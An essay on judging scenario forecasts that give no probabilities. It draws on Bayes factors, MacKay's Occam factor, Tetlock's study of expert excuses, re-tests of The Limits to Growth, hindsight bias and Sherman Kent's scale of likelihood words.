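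The economist Reinhard Selten devised a measure for forecasts that name the expected outcomes without giving probabilities. It takes the share of observations that fell among the predicted outcomes and subtracts the share of all possible outcomes that were predicted. If the planning body had predicted only growth between 2 and 4%, it would score 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If it counted a hit for any of the three bands that one of its scenarios favours, it would score 0.25, and if it had predicted all four bands, it would score 0. The measure is simple, but it treats a near miss the same as a wild one. Cueva found that in one experiment on cooperation, the best theory of this kind had a positive score even though it described the data less efficiently than a list that treated every outcome as equally probable.

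### The Occam factor

The physicist David MacKay showed that the ordinary rules of probability penalise flexible models without a separate penalty for complexity. In *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, MacKay (2003) uses this to derive Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The probabilities a model gives to all possible data must sum to one, so a model that can produce many kinds of data has to spread its probability over all of them and gives less to the data that are observed.

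One of MacKay's examples is the number sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people would explain it as "start at −1 and keep adding 4", but a certain cubic formula with fractions for coefficients also produces these four numbers exactly, and its next two are −19.9 and 1043.8. MacKay compares the explanations by how probable each *kind* of rule made the sequence before anyone saw it. If the starting number and the number to add could each be any whole number from −50 to 50, there are 101 × 101 possible "keep adding" sequences and one of them matches, a probability of about 0.0001. The cubic rule has three fractions to choose as well as a starting number, and only a few of the possible choices work, so it gives the sequence a probability of about 2.5 in a trillion. The four numbers are therefore about forty million times more probable under simple addition than under the cubic rule.

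The figure of forty million depends on the ranges MacKay chose for the numbers, as he acknowledges. Different ranges would change the size of the cubic rule's penalty but would not eliminate it.

MacKay writes the likelihood of a whole model, which he calls the evidence, as the likelihood of its best-fitting version multiplied by an *Occam factor*. This factor is a number below one that shrinks as the data rule out more of the possibilities the model initially allowed. If a model consists of several equally weighted submodels and the data rule out all but one, the Occam factor is one divided by the number of submodels. The planning body's three scenarios are submodels. With equal weights, the best-fitting scenario had a likelihood of 0.70 and the whole set had a likelihood of 0.317, so the Occam factor is about 0.45. It would have been a third if scenarios A and C had given no probability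 to growth between 2 and 4%, but they gave it a little.

This penalty is limited if planners publish weights for their scenarios. Suppose that the same scenario stays right for ten years, that growth in each year is independent of the others given the scenario, and that growth lands between 2 and 4% every time. Scenario B alone would have a Bayes factor of about 29,600 against the rival, and the set with equal weights would have one of about 9,900. The set's Bayes factor is smaller because the planners put only a third of their probability on B, but it can never fall below a third of B's, however long the record grows.

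Without weights, a longer record makes the ambiguity worse. After one year, the highest possible factor is 14 times the lowest. After two such years, the range runs from 0.04 to 7.84, a ratio of 196, and after ten it runs from about one ten-millionth to 29,600. Readers can rule out the bottom of that range by assuming that B had some reasonable weight, but they then have to choose a minimum weight that the planning body never gave.

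### What a good fit leaves out

The experimental psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler described the same problem in psychology. In *How persuasive is a good fit* (2000), they argued that their colleagues were wrong to support mathematical theories by showing that the equations could closely fit the data. They said that a reader who learns only that a theory fits still doesn't know how flexible the theory is, how firmly the data rule out what it could not fit, or how likely other outcomes were.

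The growth example shows why each of them matters. Flexibility is the total of 2.30. Three of the four bands would each have received a probability of 0.70 under one scenario or another.

The strength of the evidence depends on how firm the data are, and statistical offices revise their growth figures. Suppose the first estimate is 2.0%, and that this estimate is equally probable whether true growth is slightly below or slightly above 2%. Readers then know only that growth was between 0 and 4%. That range has a probability of 0.90 under scenario B and 0.50 under the rival, so the Bayes factor for B drops from 2.8 to 1.8, although the data still fit B.

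A rival who gives all four bands the same probability is easy to beat, because any economist would expect growth of 0 to 4% in a settled year. Against a rival who gives the bands 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, growth between 2 and 4% gives scenario B a factor of only 1.56 and the equally weighted set a factor of 0.70, so the outcome now counts against the set. A set of scenarios that looks informative compared with total ignorance may be worse than common knowledge. *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, by Wolf Vanpaemel, builds on Roberts and Pashler's paper and argues that a theory gains strong support only from a test it might plausibly have failed. By that standard, a forecaster gains no strong support from ruling out a 30% boom.

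People who reject Bayes factors can't easily avoid this conclusion. The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects Bayesian accounts of evidence but reaches a similar view. In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), she argues that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, and that people have no evidence for a claim if they have done little to find out how it might be false.

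Roberts and Pashler went further, writing that they could find no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Two other psychologists, Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe, offered six. Roberts and Pashler answered in *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* that the three examples from outside psychology, including Johannes Kepler's work on the planets, were cases of good practice. Kepler's laws ruled out some positions for a planet, so astronomers could easily see that the observations might have contradicted him. Roberts and Pashler found flaws in the three examples from psychology and concluded that there might still be no theory of the kind they had looked for. Their challenge is partly a matter of definition, since they could class any success as good practice once they saw that the theory had risked being contradicted. But their point is also that the successful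 theories had all taken that risk.

In a related comparison, MacKay notes that an Earth-centred model of the solar system can fit the planets' motions at least as well as Copernicus's model, because it has extra circles to adjust. For every planet, two of the adjustable values match the size and period of the sun's supposed path around the Earth. This match is a coincidence in the Earth-centred model, but in Copernicus's model it follows from the Earth's own orbit.

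Seth Roberts later wrote in *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*, on Science 2.0, that psychologists had relied on such fits for more than fifty years and still did. As a remedy, he and Pashler proposed first determining what a theory rules out, then checking how firmly the data agree with the theory, and then asking whether plausible alternative outcomes would have been inconsistent with it.

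Even without weights, the planning body's scenarios limit the forecast a little. No scenario gives growth of 0 to 2% a probability above 0.20, so no weighted average of them can either. Growth in that band would therefore count against the set, by a factor of 0.8 or less. In each of the other three bands, some weights would make the outcome a success and others a failure. A reader could have worked this out from the scenarios on the day they were published.

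### Vague claims can still be true

Defenders of scenarios can rightly reply that a vague claim, such as "AI will change office work," may still be true. Popper also pointed out that a claim that says less is more probable. Neither point conflicts with the arithmetic. The Bayes factor measures how far an outcome should change people's belief in a claim, so a claim can be probable even when the outcome adds little evidence for it.

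Yudkowsky's walnut example shows how prior probability and evidence combine. There are a hundred exact theories, one for each possible two-digit ending of a price, and ten group theories, each covering a range such as the fifties. If prices are as likely to be fixed as to wander within a group of ten, each group theory starts out ten times as probable as each exact theory. A first price ending in 51 favors the exact theory for 51 over the fifties theory by ten to one, which makes them equally probable. A second price ending in 51 makes the exact theory ten times as probable. If the next prices end in 52 and 58 instead, the fifties theory becomes far more probable. Each price ending in the fifties also favors the fifties theory over one that treats all hundred endings alike, because the fifties theory gives that ending a probability of 9% rather than 1%.

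Someone who had good reasons to believe a vague claim beforehand may go on believing it, but they can't cite an outcome as a new reason if the claim would have fitted it anyway. A planner who thought it 95% probable that AI would change office work learns almost nothing about whether their model of AI is good when that happens.

*Why I'm not a Bayesian* argues that claims in natural language are often neither simply true nor simply false, because words such as "tall" have no sharp boundary, and that reasoners should use degrees of truth. If growth is 2.1%, for example, "growth was strong" might be somewhat true. The forecast "growth will be strong" therefore has no Bayes factor until somebody says how to treat borderline cases. But the growth figure itself is not ambiguous, so a forecaster who prefers degrees of truth can still give a probability for each range of growth figures, and those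 probabilities must still add up to one.

### Honest uncertainty

Forecasters may also object that these calculations favor bold forecasts over honest ones. If nobody can predict next year's growth, a wide distribution is the right forecast, and an organization that publishes three very different scenarios may be admitting how little anyone knows.

Over time, a precise forecast gains more evidence than an honestly uncertain one only if the forecaster has the knowledge to support it. Suppose growth is equally likely to fall in each band, independently every year. Each year's result then multiplies the odds for scenario B against the rival by 2.8 in one band and by 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 in the other three. After ten years, the evidence will typically favour the rival by about 400 to one. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's price example, if only one of three results in the fifties is 51, the theory that put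 nearly all its probability on 51 does far worse than the one that spread its probability widely.

Yudkowsky also recommends scoring forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe, so they gain nothing by overstating or understating their confidence. A forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question can be perfectly calibrated but will still get a mediocre score.

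Unlike a missing distribution, a wide one can be tested. The rival in the growth example is as uncertain as possible, yet it has a likelihood of exactly 0.25 whichever band occurs, and a few decades of growth figures would show whether the four bands were equally common. Forecasters who are honest about their uncertainty do gain only modest evidence from each success. Someone who gave growth between 2 and 4% a 30% chance can't later claim to have predicted it.

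The psychologist Paul Meehl contrasted physics, where theories predict exact quantities, with the social sciences, where they often predict only a direction. If a theory predicts only that growth will rise next year, and a coin toss would be right half the time, a correct prediction favours the theory over the coin by at most two to one. *OK I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl and* (2026) accepts Meehl's diagnosis but rejects the idea that social scientists should therefore build and test models like those of physics. It calls well-known formal models in these fields, such as prospect theory, gross oversimplifications that serve as guides to thinking. That is a good reason not to invent false precision about how the economy works, but a weaker reason to withhold probabilities, since a forecaster who distrusts every model can still give growth above 4% a one-in-ten chance.

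### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Some philosophers and statisticians reply that a rational person need not have a single probability for everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a person's state of belief to a committee whose members disagree. Each member has a complete set of ordinary probabilities, and the committee as a whole represents what the person believes. When evidence arrives, all the members update their probabilities in the usual way.

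One argument for imprecise probabilities compares two coins. You have seen one land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and you know nothing about the other. If you must give a single number, you have to say 50% for both, though your evidence about them is very different. The members of a committee can all say 50% for the first coin while their estimates for the second range from 0 to 100%. The encyclopedia also borrows a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then more toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to name a particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, thought that in some cases a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

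On this view, the planning body was not wrong to leave out the weights. Its belief was the set of all possible weightings, so the likelihood of growth between 2 and 4% was the whole interval from 0.05 to 0.70, and the Bayes factor was the interval from 0.2 to 2.8. I see no flaw in this as a description of deep ignorance.

The forecaster who said 90% got a Bayes factor of 1.5 over the one who said 60% because each of them gave one number. If a committee whose members ranged from 20% to 90% had replaced the more confident forecaster, the Bayes factor would run from 0.33 to 1.5. That range includes 1, so the growth would favour neither side. The planning body's interval of 0.2 to 2.8 also includes 1. Defenders of imprecise probability can accept this, since they never claimed that every outcome would be informative. But they can't then cite the 2.8, which comes from the one committee member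 who was certain of scenario B.

A committee whose members hold every possible weighting also has trouble learning. Growth between 2 and 4% favours B over A by fourteen to one, so every member who began with a weight on B above 0 and below 100% now raises it. But some members began arbitrarily close to 0 and others arbitrarily close to 100%, so the committee's weights on B still range from 0 to 100%. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* traces the objection to Roger White and Aron Vallinder. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* argues that the problem is widespread, while Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that it does not affect a large class of imprecise beliefs.

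The growth scenarios show how a planner can escape it. Suppose the planning body had given no exact weights but had said that each scenario had at least a 20% chance. The weight on B would then start between 20% and 60%, and after one year of growth between 2 and 4% it would lie between 52% and 89%. The Bayes factor against the rival would be between 0.84 and 1.88, so it would still be unclear whether the outcome favoured the set. If the same scenario held for a second year and growth was again between 2 and 4%, the combined factor for both years would be between 1.7 and 4.8, and every member of the committee would agree that the evidence favoured the set.

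## Choosing the matching scenario after the event

A planning body that cites whichever of its scenarios fitted best claims more credit than any forecast can justify, as the total of 2.30 in the growth example showed. People who write or support real scenarios have even more freedom, because they can also adjust the date, the conditions and the standard for a match.

The simplest method is to pick the scenario closest to what happened. In 2010 the Rockefeller Foundation and the consultancy Global Business Network published four scenarios about technology in poor countries. In one of them, Lock Step, a flu from wild geese breaks out in 2012, infects nearly a fifth of the world's population and kills eight million people, and governments impose quarantines. In 2020 social media users shared Lock Step as a prediction of Covid-19, and some took it as proof of a plot, while the other three scenarios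 got no such attention.

Forecasters can also relax a prediction's date after the event. In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book. He counted 115 as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning roughly that they were a year or two late. A year is a small error over a decade, and a tolerance of two years would have been reasonable if he had announced it in the book.

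People who make conditional projections can say afterward that the conditions were not met. In January 2009 Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, advisers to President-elect Barack Obama, projected that US unemployment would peak at about 8% with an economic stimulus and 9% without one. Congress passed a stimulus, and unemployment reached 10% that October. Defenders replied that the economy had been in worse shape than anyone knew. Later data gave them some support. Government statisticians first estimated that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, and later put the figure above 8%. Readers could check this defense because the projection had numbers in it.

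Finally, forecasters can say that the event nearly happened. Anyone who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could point to the referendum of October 1995, which the separatists lost by 50.6% to 49.4%. Such a close result is some evidence in their favor. But people who had predicted that Canada would stay united seldom mentioned that they had nearly been wrong.

### How experts defended failed forecasts

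The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied these excuses in a project that ran for almost twenty years, which he reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 experts, most of them with doctorates, about elections, economies and wars. According to Collins's notes, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the experts divided ten points among them by how likely they thought each was.

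The experts barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, though they beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Reviewers have often overstated how badly they did, according to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), a later paper that reuses some of Tetlock's data. Most of the questions came due within one, three or five years, so Tetlock could go back to experts whose forecasts had failed and ask them what had happened. He called their replies *belief-system defences* and listed seven:

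- The conditions for the forecast were never met.
- A shock from outside upset it.
- The predicted event almost happened.
- The event will still happen, and only the timing was off.
- Politics is too unpredictable for anyone to judge a forecaster by one result.
- The forecast was "the right mistake", because erring in the other direction would have been worse.
- Something improbable happened, as improbable things sometimes do.

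Any of these defences can be true, but experts applied them unevenly, which is evidence that they used them to protect their beliefs. Experts whose forecasts had failed agreed with the defences more than experts whose forecasts had come true. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, experts commonly pleaded a near miss for themselves, but almost none suggested the same allowance for others. Tetlock also adjusted the scores to allow for the defences, and the weakest forecasters still scored worse.

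Tetlock called these weaker forecasters hedgehogs, who know one big idea and apply it everywhere, and contrasted them with foxes, who draw on many small ideas. Before the outcomes were known, he had asked the experts how probable various outcomes would be if their own view was right, and how probable if a rival view was. He could then calculate how much each surprise should have lowered their confidence. Foxes lowered theirs by about 59% of that amount, and hedgehogs by 19%. For example, if an expert should have dropped from 80% confidence to 40%, a typical fox would have dropped to about 56% and a typical hedgehog only to about 72%.

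Tetlock's experts found ways to explain their failures, but he could still score them because they had given numbers. Someone who publishes only scenarios can't be scored this way. Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* tracks experts' reactions to conditional forecasts as events unfolded, which was possible only because the experts had said in advance what they expected.

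### How many scenarios make a match cheap

Suppose that each of five scenarios has a 20% chance of resembling the outcome by luck, independently of the others. The chance that all five miss is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one looks right is 67%. If readers are more generous about dates and near misses, each scenario might have a 40% chance, which would raise the chance that at least one looks right to 92%.

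| Independent scenarios | At least one match, if each has a 20% chance | At least one match, if each has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 49% | 78% |
| 5 | 67% | 92% |
| 12 | 93% | 99.8% |

A match from a set of five is therefore weak evidence of insight. Even if insightful writers were certain to include a matching scenario, the Bayes factor in favour of insight over luck would be only 1 / 0.67, or about 1.5. If a writer had published only one scenario, the same match could give a factor of up to 5.

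The 67% figure assumes that the scenarios are independent, but they seldom are. If all five assume that AI progress continues, they will tend to match or fail to match together, and the chance of at least one match falls towards 20%. If no two scenarios could match the same outcome, the five 20% chances add up to 100%. Writers usually try to make their scenarios differ in important ways, so 67% may be too low.

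### The Limits to Growth

The scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) have been compared with data more often than almost any others. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of MIT wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. They built a computer model, World3, which links population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100, and published twelve runs of it without probabilities.

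Later writers have mostly discussed three runs. In the "standard run", people go on behaving as they did from 1900 to 1970, and growth continues until population and industry collapse around the middle of the twenty-first century. In "comprehensive technology", resources are practically unlimited and factories cut pollution to a quarter of its 1970 rate, but collapse still comes, later in the century. The "stabilized world" adds changes in behaviour, such as two-child families, and avoids collapse. The book described its graphs as predictive "only in the most limited sense of the word".

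Opponents also matched the book to events, but chose a reading that made it wrong. For decades they wrote that the book had predicted collapse by 2000, and the United Nations Environment Programme repeated the claim in 2002. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, showed that the claim was false, because the world economy was still growing in 2000 in every run.

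Graham Turner, then at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared the three runs with data for 1970 to 2000. He left out the years before 1970 because the modellers had used them to set up World3. The table gives the percentage by which each run was above or below the real figure in 2000. Some entries are ranges because Turner used more than one measure.

| | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
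|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | +15 | +5 | −30 |
| Death rate | +40 | −10 | 0 |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to +30 | −10 to +20 |
| Services per person | −5 to +30 | +35 to +80 | +45 to +90 |
| Food per person | −5 | +100 | +25 |
| Industrial output per person | +5 | +35 | +10 |
| Pollution | +15 | −55 | −55 |

The standard run was clearly the best on food, services, industrial output and pollution. Its perfect score on population is less impressive because, as Turner notes, errors in its birth and death rates cancelled out. The resource data were little help in choosing between the runs. Between 76% and 91% of the original stock remained in 2000, depending on the estimate of how much fuel was originally in the ground. The other two runs fell within that range, and the standard run was about 5% below the lower estimate.

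Turner also compared how fast each variable was changing in 2000 and allowed an error of up to 50%. The standard run exceeded that limit on death rates (70%), pollution (80%) and resources (at least 80%), as well as on some measures of services. He still concluded that the run was well within the margins of uncertainty for nearly all the data, in both size and trend, which is too generous by his own limits.

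The data distinguished the standard run from the other two runs, but did not show whether a collapse was coming. A forecast of growth through 2000 with no later collapse would have fitted those thirty years about as well, so the Bayes factor between the two views is close to 1. Turner replies that the parts of World3 interact, so a serious flaw in one would have spread to the others and spoiled the fit. This is a reasonable argument for trusting the model somewhat more, although the errors in births and deaths show that flaws can also hide each other. Turner also wrote that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or accurate advance knowledge of the thresholds that trigger it. Smithsonian magazine's *Looking Back on the Limits of Growth* was less careful, telling readers that recent research supported the study's conclusions and that the world was "on track for disaster".

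In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), Turner found that the standard run still fitted well after about forty years. Gaya Herrington got a different result in *Update to limits to growth* (2021). She used a version of World3 that its creators had revised for their 2004 book, and compared four runs with ten variables. One of the four, BAU2, is the standard run with twice the resources. Society still collapses in BAU2, but from pollution. By about 1990 it was clear that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and Randers suggested that pollution would end growth instead.

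Herrington counted how often each run came closest to the data, allowing ties. The technology run came closest on seven variables, BAU2 on six, the standard run on four and the stabilized world on three. On two variables, food and humanity's ecological footprint, no run fitted well enough to count. The margins were thin. On human welfare, the technology run counted as closest only because its rate of change was off by 40%, within the permitted 50%, while BAU2 was off by 62% and the stabilized world by 67%. Herrington warned that one more year of data could change such results. For pollution, the runs were about 20% too low against one real-world measure and more than 60% too high against another.

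She also explained that the runs were hard to separate because they barely diverge before 2020 in the revised model. Her two best-fitting runs differ on what most readers care about, since BAU2 ends in collapse and the technology run in a moderate decline. She concluded that World3 left open which of these would happen. The Club of Rome published an account of her work under the headline *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), although *The Limits to Growth* (1972) had denied making forecasts in the ordinary sense.

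Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and used a computer to adjust World3's settings to fit recent data better. According to the commentary *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, they varied 35 settings to match eight series of data. The refitted model still produces a collapse, but most of its peaks are higher and come a few years later. A blog post on their results, *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, begins by insisting that models are not predictions, then says they can start to be seen as predictive tools as the future gets closer. A writer who follows that rule decides whether a run was a forecast at about the time its success or failure becomes visible.

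Critics also say that the collapse depends on finely tuned settings. The Foresight Institute's *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism* claims that changing three of the model's settings by 10% makes it disappear. Herrington cites later work by Turner, who re-ran the model with changes that critics had proposed and found that they altered the path a good deal but did not prevent a collapse.

Unlike most people who praise old scenarios, Turner and Herrington compared several runs, not only the alarming one, set tolerances, and published the misses along with the hits. Herrington's result went against the earlier finding that the world was following the standard run. They could make these comparisons because World3's published runs included curves for named quantities, which is far more than most scenario writers offer. The coming years will test the model much better than the last fifty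 did, because growth stops in both of Herrington's best-fitting runs within about a decade of 2020.

### Hindsight and the Barnum effect

People can match scenarios to events without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Groups told that a different outcome had occurred gave that outcome a higher probability instead. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still inflated its probability.

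Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested whether people misremember their own forecasts. Before President Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students how probable various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the same students to recall their answers. Most remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Many of Tetlock's experts made the same mistake, and he pointed out that it is hard to convince people they were wrong if they remember being right.

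Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies of the effect and found an average shift of 0.39 standard deviations, which is modest but consistent. Jieying Chen, Gilad Feldman and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a shift of 0.60. A scenario writer who recorded no probability cannot check their memory of what they expected, so "we always thought that one was likely" may be a sincere mistake.

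Readers can mistake vague statements for specific ones. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test, then gave them all the same profile, presented as an individual one. He had taken most of its thirteen statements from an astrology book. One was that the reader had a good deal of unused ability. On average, the students rated the profile's accuracy at 4.26 out of 5. Paul Meehl later popularised the name *Barnum effect* for this, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

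C. R. Snyder (1974) showed that apparent precision makes the effect stronger. He gave people identical horoscopes, which they rated 3.2 out of 5 when told that the text was true of people in general, 3.8 when told it was based on the year and month of their birth, and 4.4 when told it was also based on the day. These experiments did not test scenarios, and people may accept a flattering description of themselves more readily than a description of the economy. But the experiments show that a reader's feeling that a text fits is poor evidence that it fits one case better than others.

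### Whether it matters that a fit came afterwards

Some philosophers think the evidence for a hypothesis doesn't depend on when somebody thought of it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". On this view, the evidence depends on how probable the hypothesis makes the data. The likelihood of growth between 2 and 4% is 0.70 under scenario B whether the planners wrote B before or after the growth figure came out.

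Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and astronomers later measured the excess at 43 seconds of arc per century. In 1915 Albert Einstein found that general relativity implied this amount. Physicists count the result as strong evidence for the theory, although astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than fifty years.

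Patrick Maher (1988) gave an example to support the view that predictions made in advance count for more. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and adds a guess about the hundredth. Another writes down predictions for all hundred tosses before the first, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both now have the same list, matching the same 99 tosses, but anyone would trust the second person's guess about the last toss far more, because that person must have some way of knowing how the coin will land. The date of the list matters because it is evidence of how the writer made it.

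Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) explain in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* when this kind of information is useful. Real data contain noise, and a curve with enough adjustable parameters can fit the noise along with the underlying pattern. Such an *overfitted* curve matches the old data closely but predicts new data badly. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two researchers. Annie draws a curve through all the data, while Penny draws hers using only some of the data and then correctly predicts the rest. Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, but Annie may have.

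But Penny's advantage may disappear if we can inspect Annie's method. If she chose her curve with a rule that subtracts a penalty for every adjustable part, such as the Akaike information criterion, we know she guarded against overfitting. Her curve may then be better than Penny's, because she had more data. Hitchcock and Sober therefore value prediction as a sign of good method, not for its own sake. The refitted World3 is like Annie's curve. It has 35 settings and was fitted to eight series of data, so a close fit up to the 2020s can't by itself rule out overfitting, but data from the 2030s could expose it.

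Readers have the most reason to discount a match noticed only after the event when they can't inspect the method. Organisations that publish scenarios without probabilities don't usually disclose how many other scenarios they considered, or how closely events must resemble a scenario to count as a match.

John Worrall, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks that whether data support a theory depends on how they were used. If scientists use a result to set an adjustable part of a theory, the theory was bound to fit that result, so the fit can't support the theory as a whole. It does support the resulting version of the theory, for anyone who already accepts the general theory. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't say what wavelength yellow sodium light has. Physicists can calculate the wavelength from the stripes the light makes after passing through two slits. Given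 the wave theory, those stripes are excellent evidence for that wavelength, but they are not evidence for the wave theory itself, because a different pattern would have led to a different wavelength. By contrast, Mercury's orbit supports relativity because Einstein had no constant to adjust to it.

Worrall's account explains why Turner was right to leave out 1900 to 1970. Meadows and colleagues had used those decades to choose World3's settings, so the fit over that period supports the settings only for someone who already accepts the model. The data from 1970 to 2000 played no part in producing the three runs, but readers used them to choose the standard run, much as physicists use the stripes to choose a wavelength. The growth figure in the earlier example likewise helped readers choose among the scenarios but gave little support to the planning body's overall picture.

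Even if Worrall is right, a scenario chosen after the event can still provide some evidence, as long as readers discount that evidence to allow for the choice. If they gave each of the twelve runs in *The Limits to Growth* equal weight, evidence that favoured the standard run over a rival by a hundred to one would favour the whole book over that rival by at least eight to one.

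## Vague likelihood words and loose outcome criteria

People can reinterpret a forecast to fit events afterwards only if its wording is vague. Some forecasts are vague about how likely an event is, with phrases such as "a serious possibility", and others about the event itself, with phrases such as "disruption to jobs". Many scenarios are vague about both.

### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts assessed whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shook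 the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their odds in favor of an invasion ranged from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. They had all approved the same wording while disagreeing about how probable an invasion was.

No invasion came. The board member who had thought an invasion least likely had given this outcome an 80% chance, Kent had given it 35%, and the member who had thought an invasion most likely had given it 20%. The outcome favoured the first member's estimate over the last member's by four to one, but nobody could count it for or against the published estimate, which fitted both opinions. A longer record would not have helped much. If the board had used the same phrase about a hundred different threats and anywhere from 20 to 80 of them had materialised, some member could have said that the result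 matched what the phrase meant.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a more serious misunderstanding. In 1961 the American military chiefs privately gave a force of Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They wrote to President John F. Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the sentence thought readers would take "fair" to mean "not too good", but Kennedy read it as favourable odds. He approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed within days.

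After the Yugoslav estimate, Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give likelihood words fixed meanings. They first chose eleven phrases and assigned odds to each, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. So they started again, this time with the odds, and settled on five ranges.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
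| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The chart has no phrase for a 15% chance. Still, someone could collect a hundred events that analysts had called "probable" and check whether roughly 63 to 87 of them had happened.

Kent kept "possible" off this scale. He wanted analysts to use it only for something important whose odds they could not estimate, as a signal that readers should make contingency plans, and he forbade adjectives such as "serious" or "distinct" in front of it. Under this rule, a writer can call a scenario possible to admit that they don't know its odds. But Kent warned that readers will stop noticing the signal if writers often use the word for things of little consequence.

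Several colleagues resisted the chart. Kent called them the poets, as opposed to the mathematicians. They thought phrases such as "may well" carried a useful flavour, and that replacing them with fixed terms would give the language a bogus precision. Kent conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully a writer chooses the word. The analysts never printed the chart in their estimates.

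### How far readers differ

Later experiments have mostly supported the poets' point about readers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies in which people put numbers on 145 terms. On average they took "rare" to mean 10% and "very likely" to mean 84%, but their answers varied widely both within and between studies. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports an early survey of intelligence staff, who generally agreed about "probable" but disagreed widely about other expressions.

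The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, publishes definitions of its likelihood words, so researchers can check whether readers understand them as intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois thirteen sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the panel had meant in each. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the panel's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each likelihood phrase.

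| Phrase | The panel's definition | Median answer, no numbers in the sentence | Median answer, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without numbers, the typical reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The study's design may explain some of this confusion. Budescu and colleagues reversed some of the panel's sentences to balance the set, and as a result three of the six sentences with these phrases had a double negative, such as a claim that heatwaves were very unlikely not to become more frequent.

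The table of definitions helped little. Volunteers also gave the lowest and highest probability they thought each phrase allowed. Only 6% of those who had the table gave a range for "very likely" that stayed above 90%, compared with 3% of those without it. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%. According to Fordham University, where Budescu later worked, he and his colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Most of them put "very likely" at around 70%, and printing the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases.

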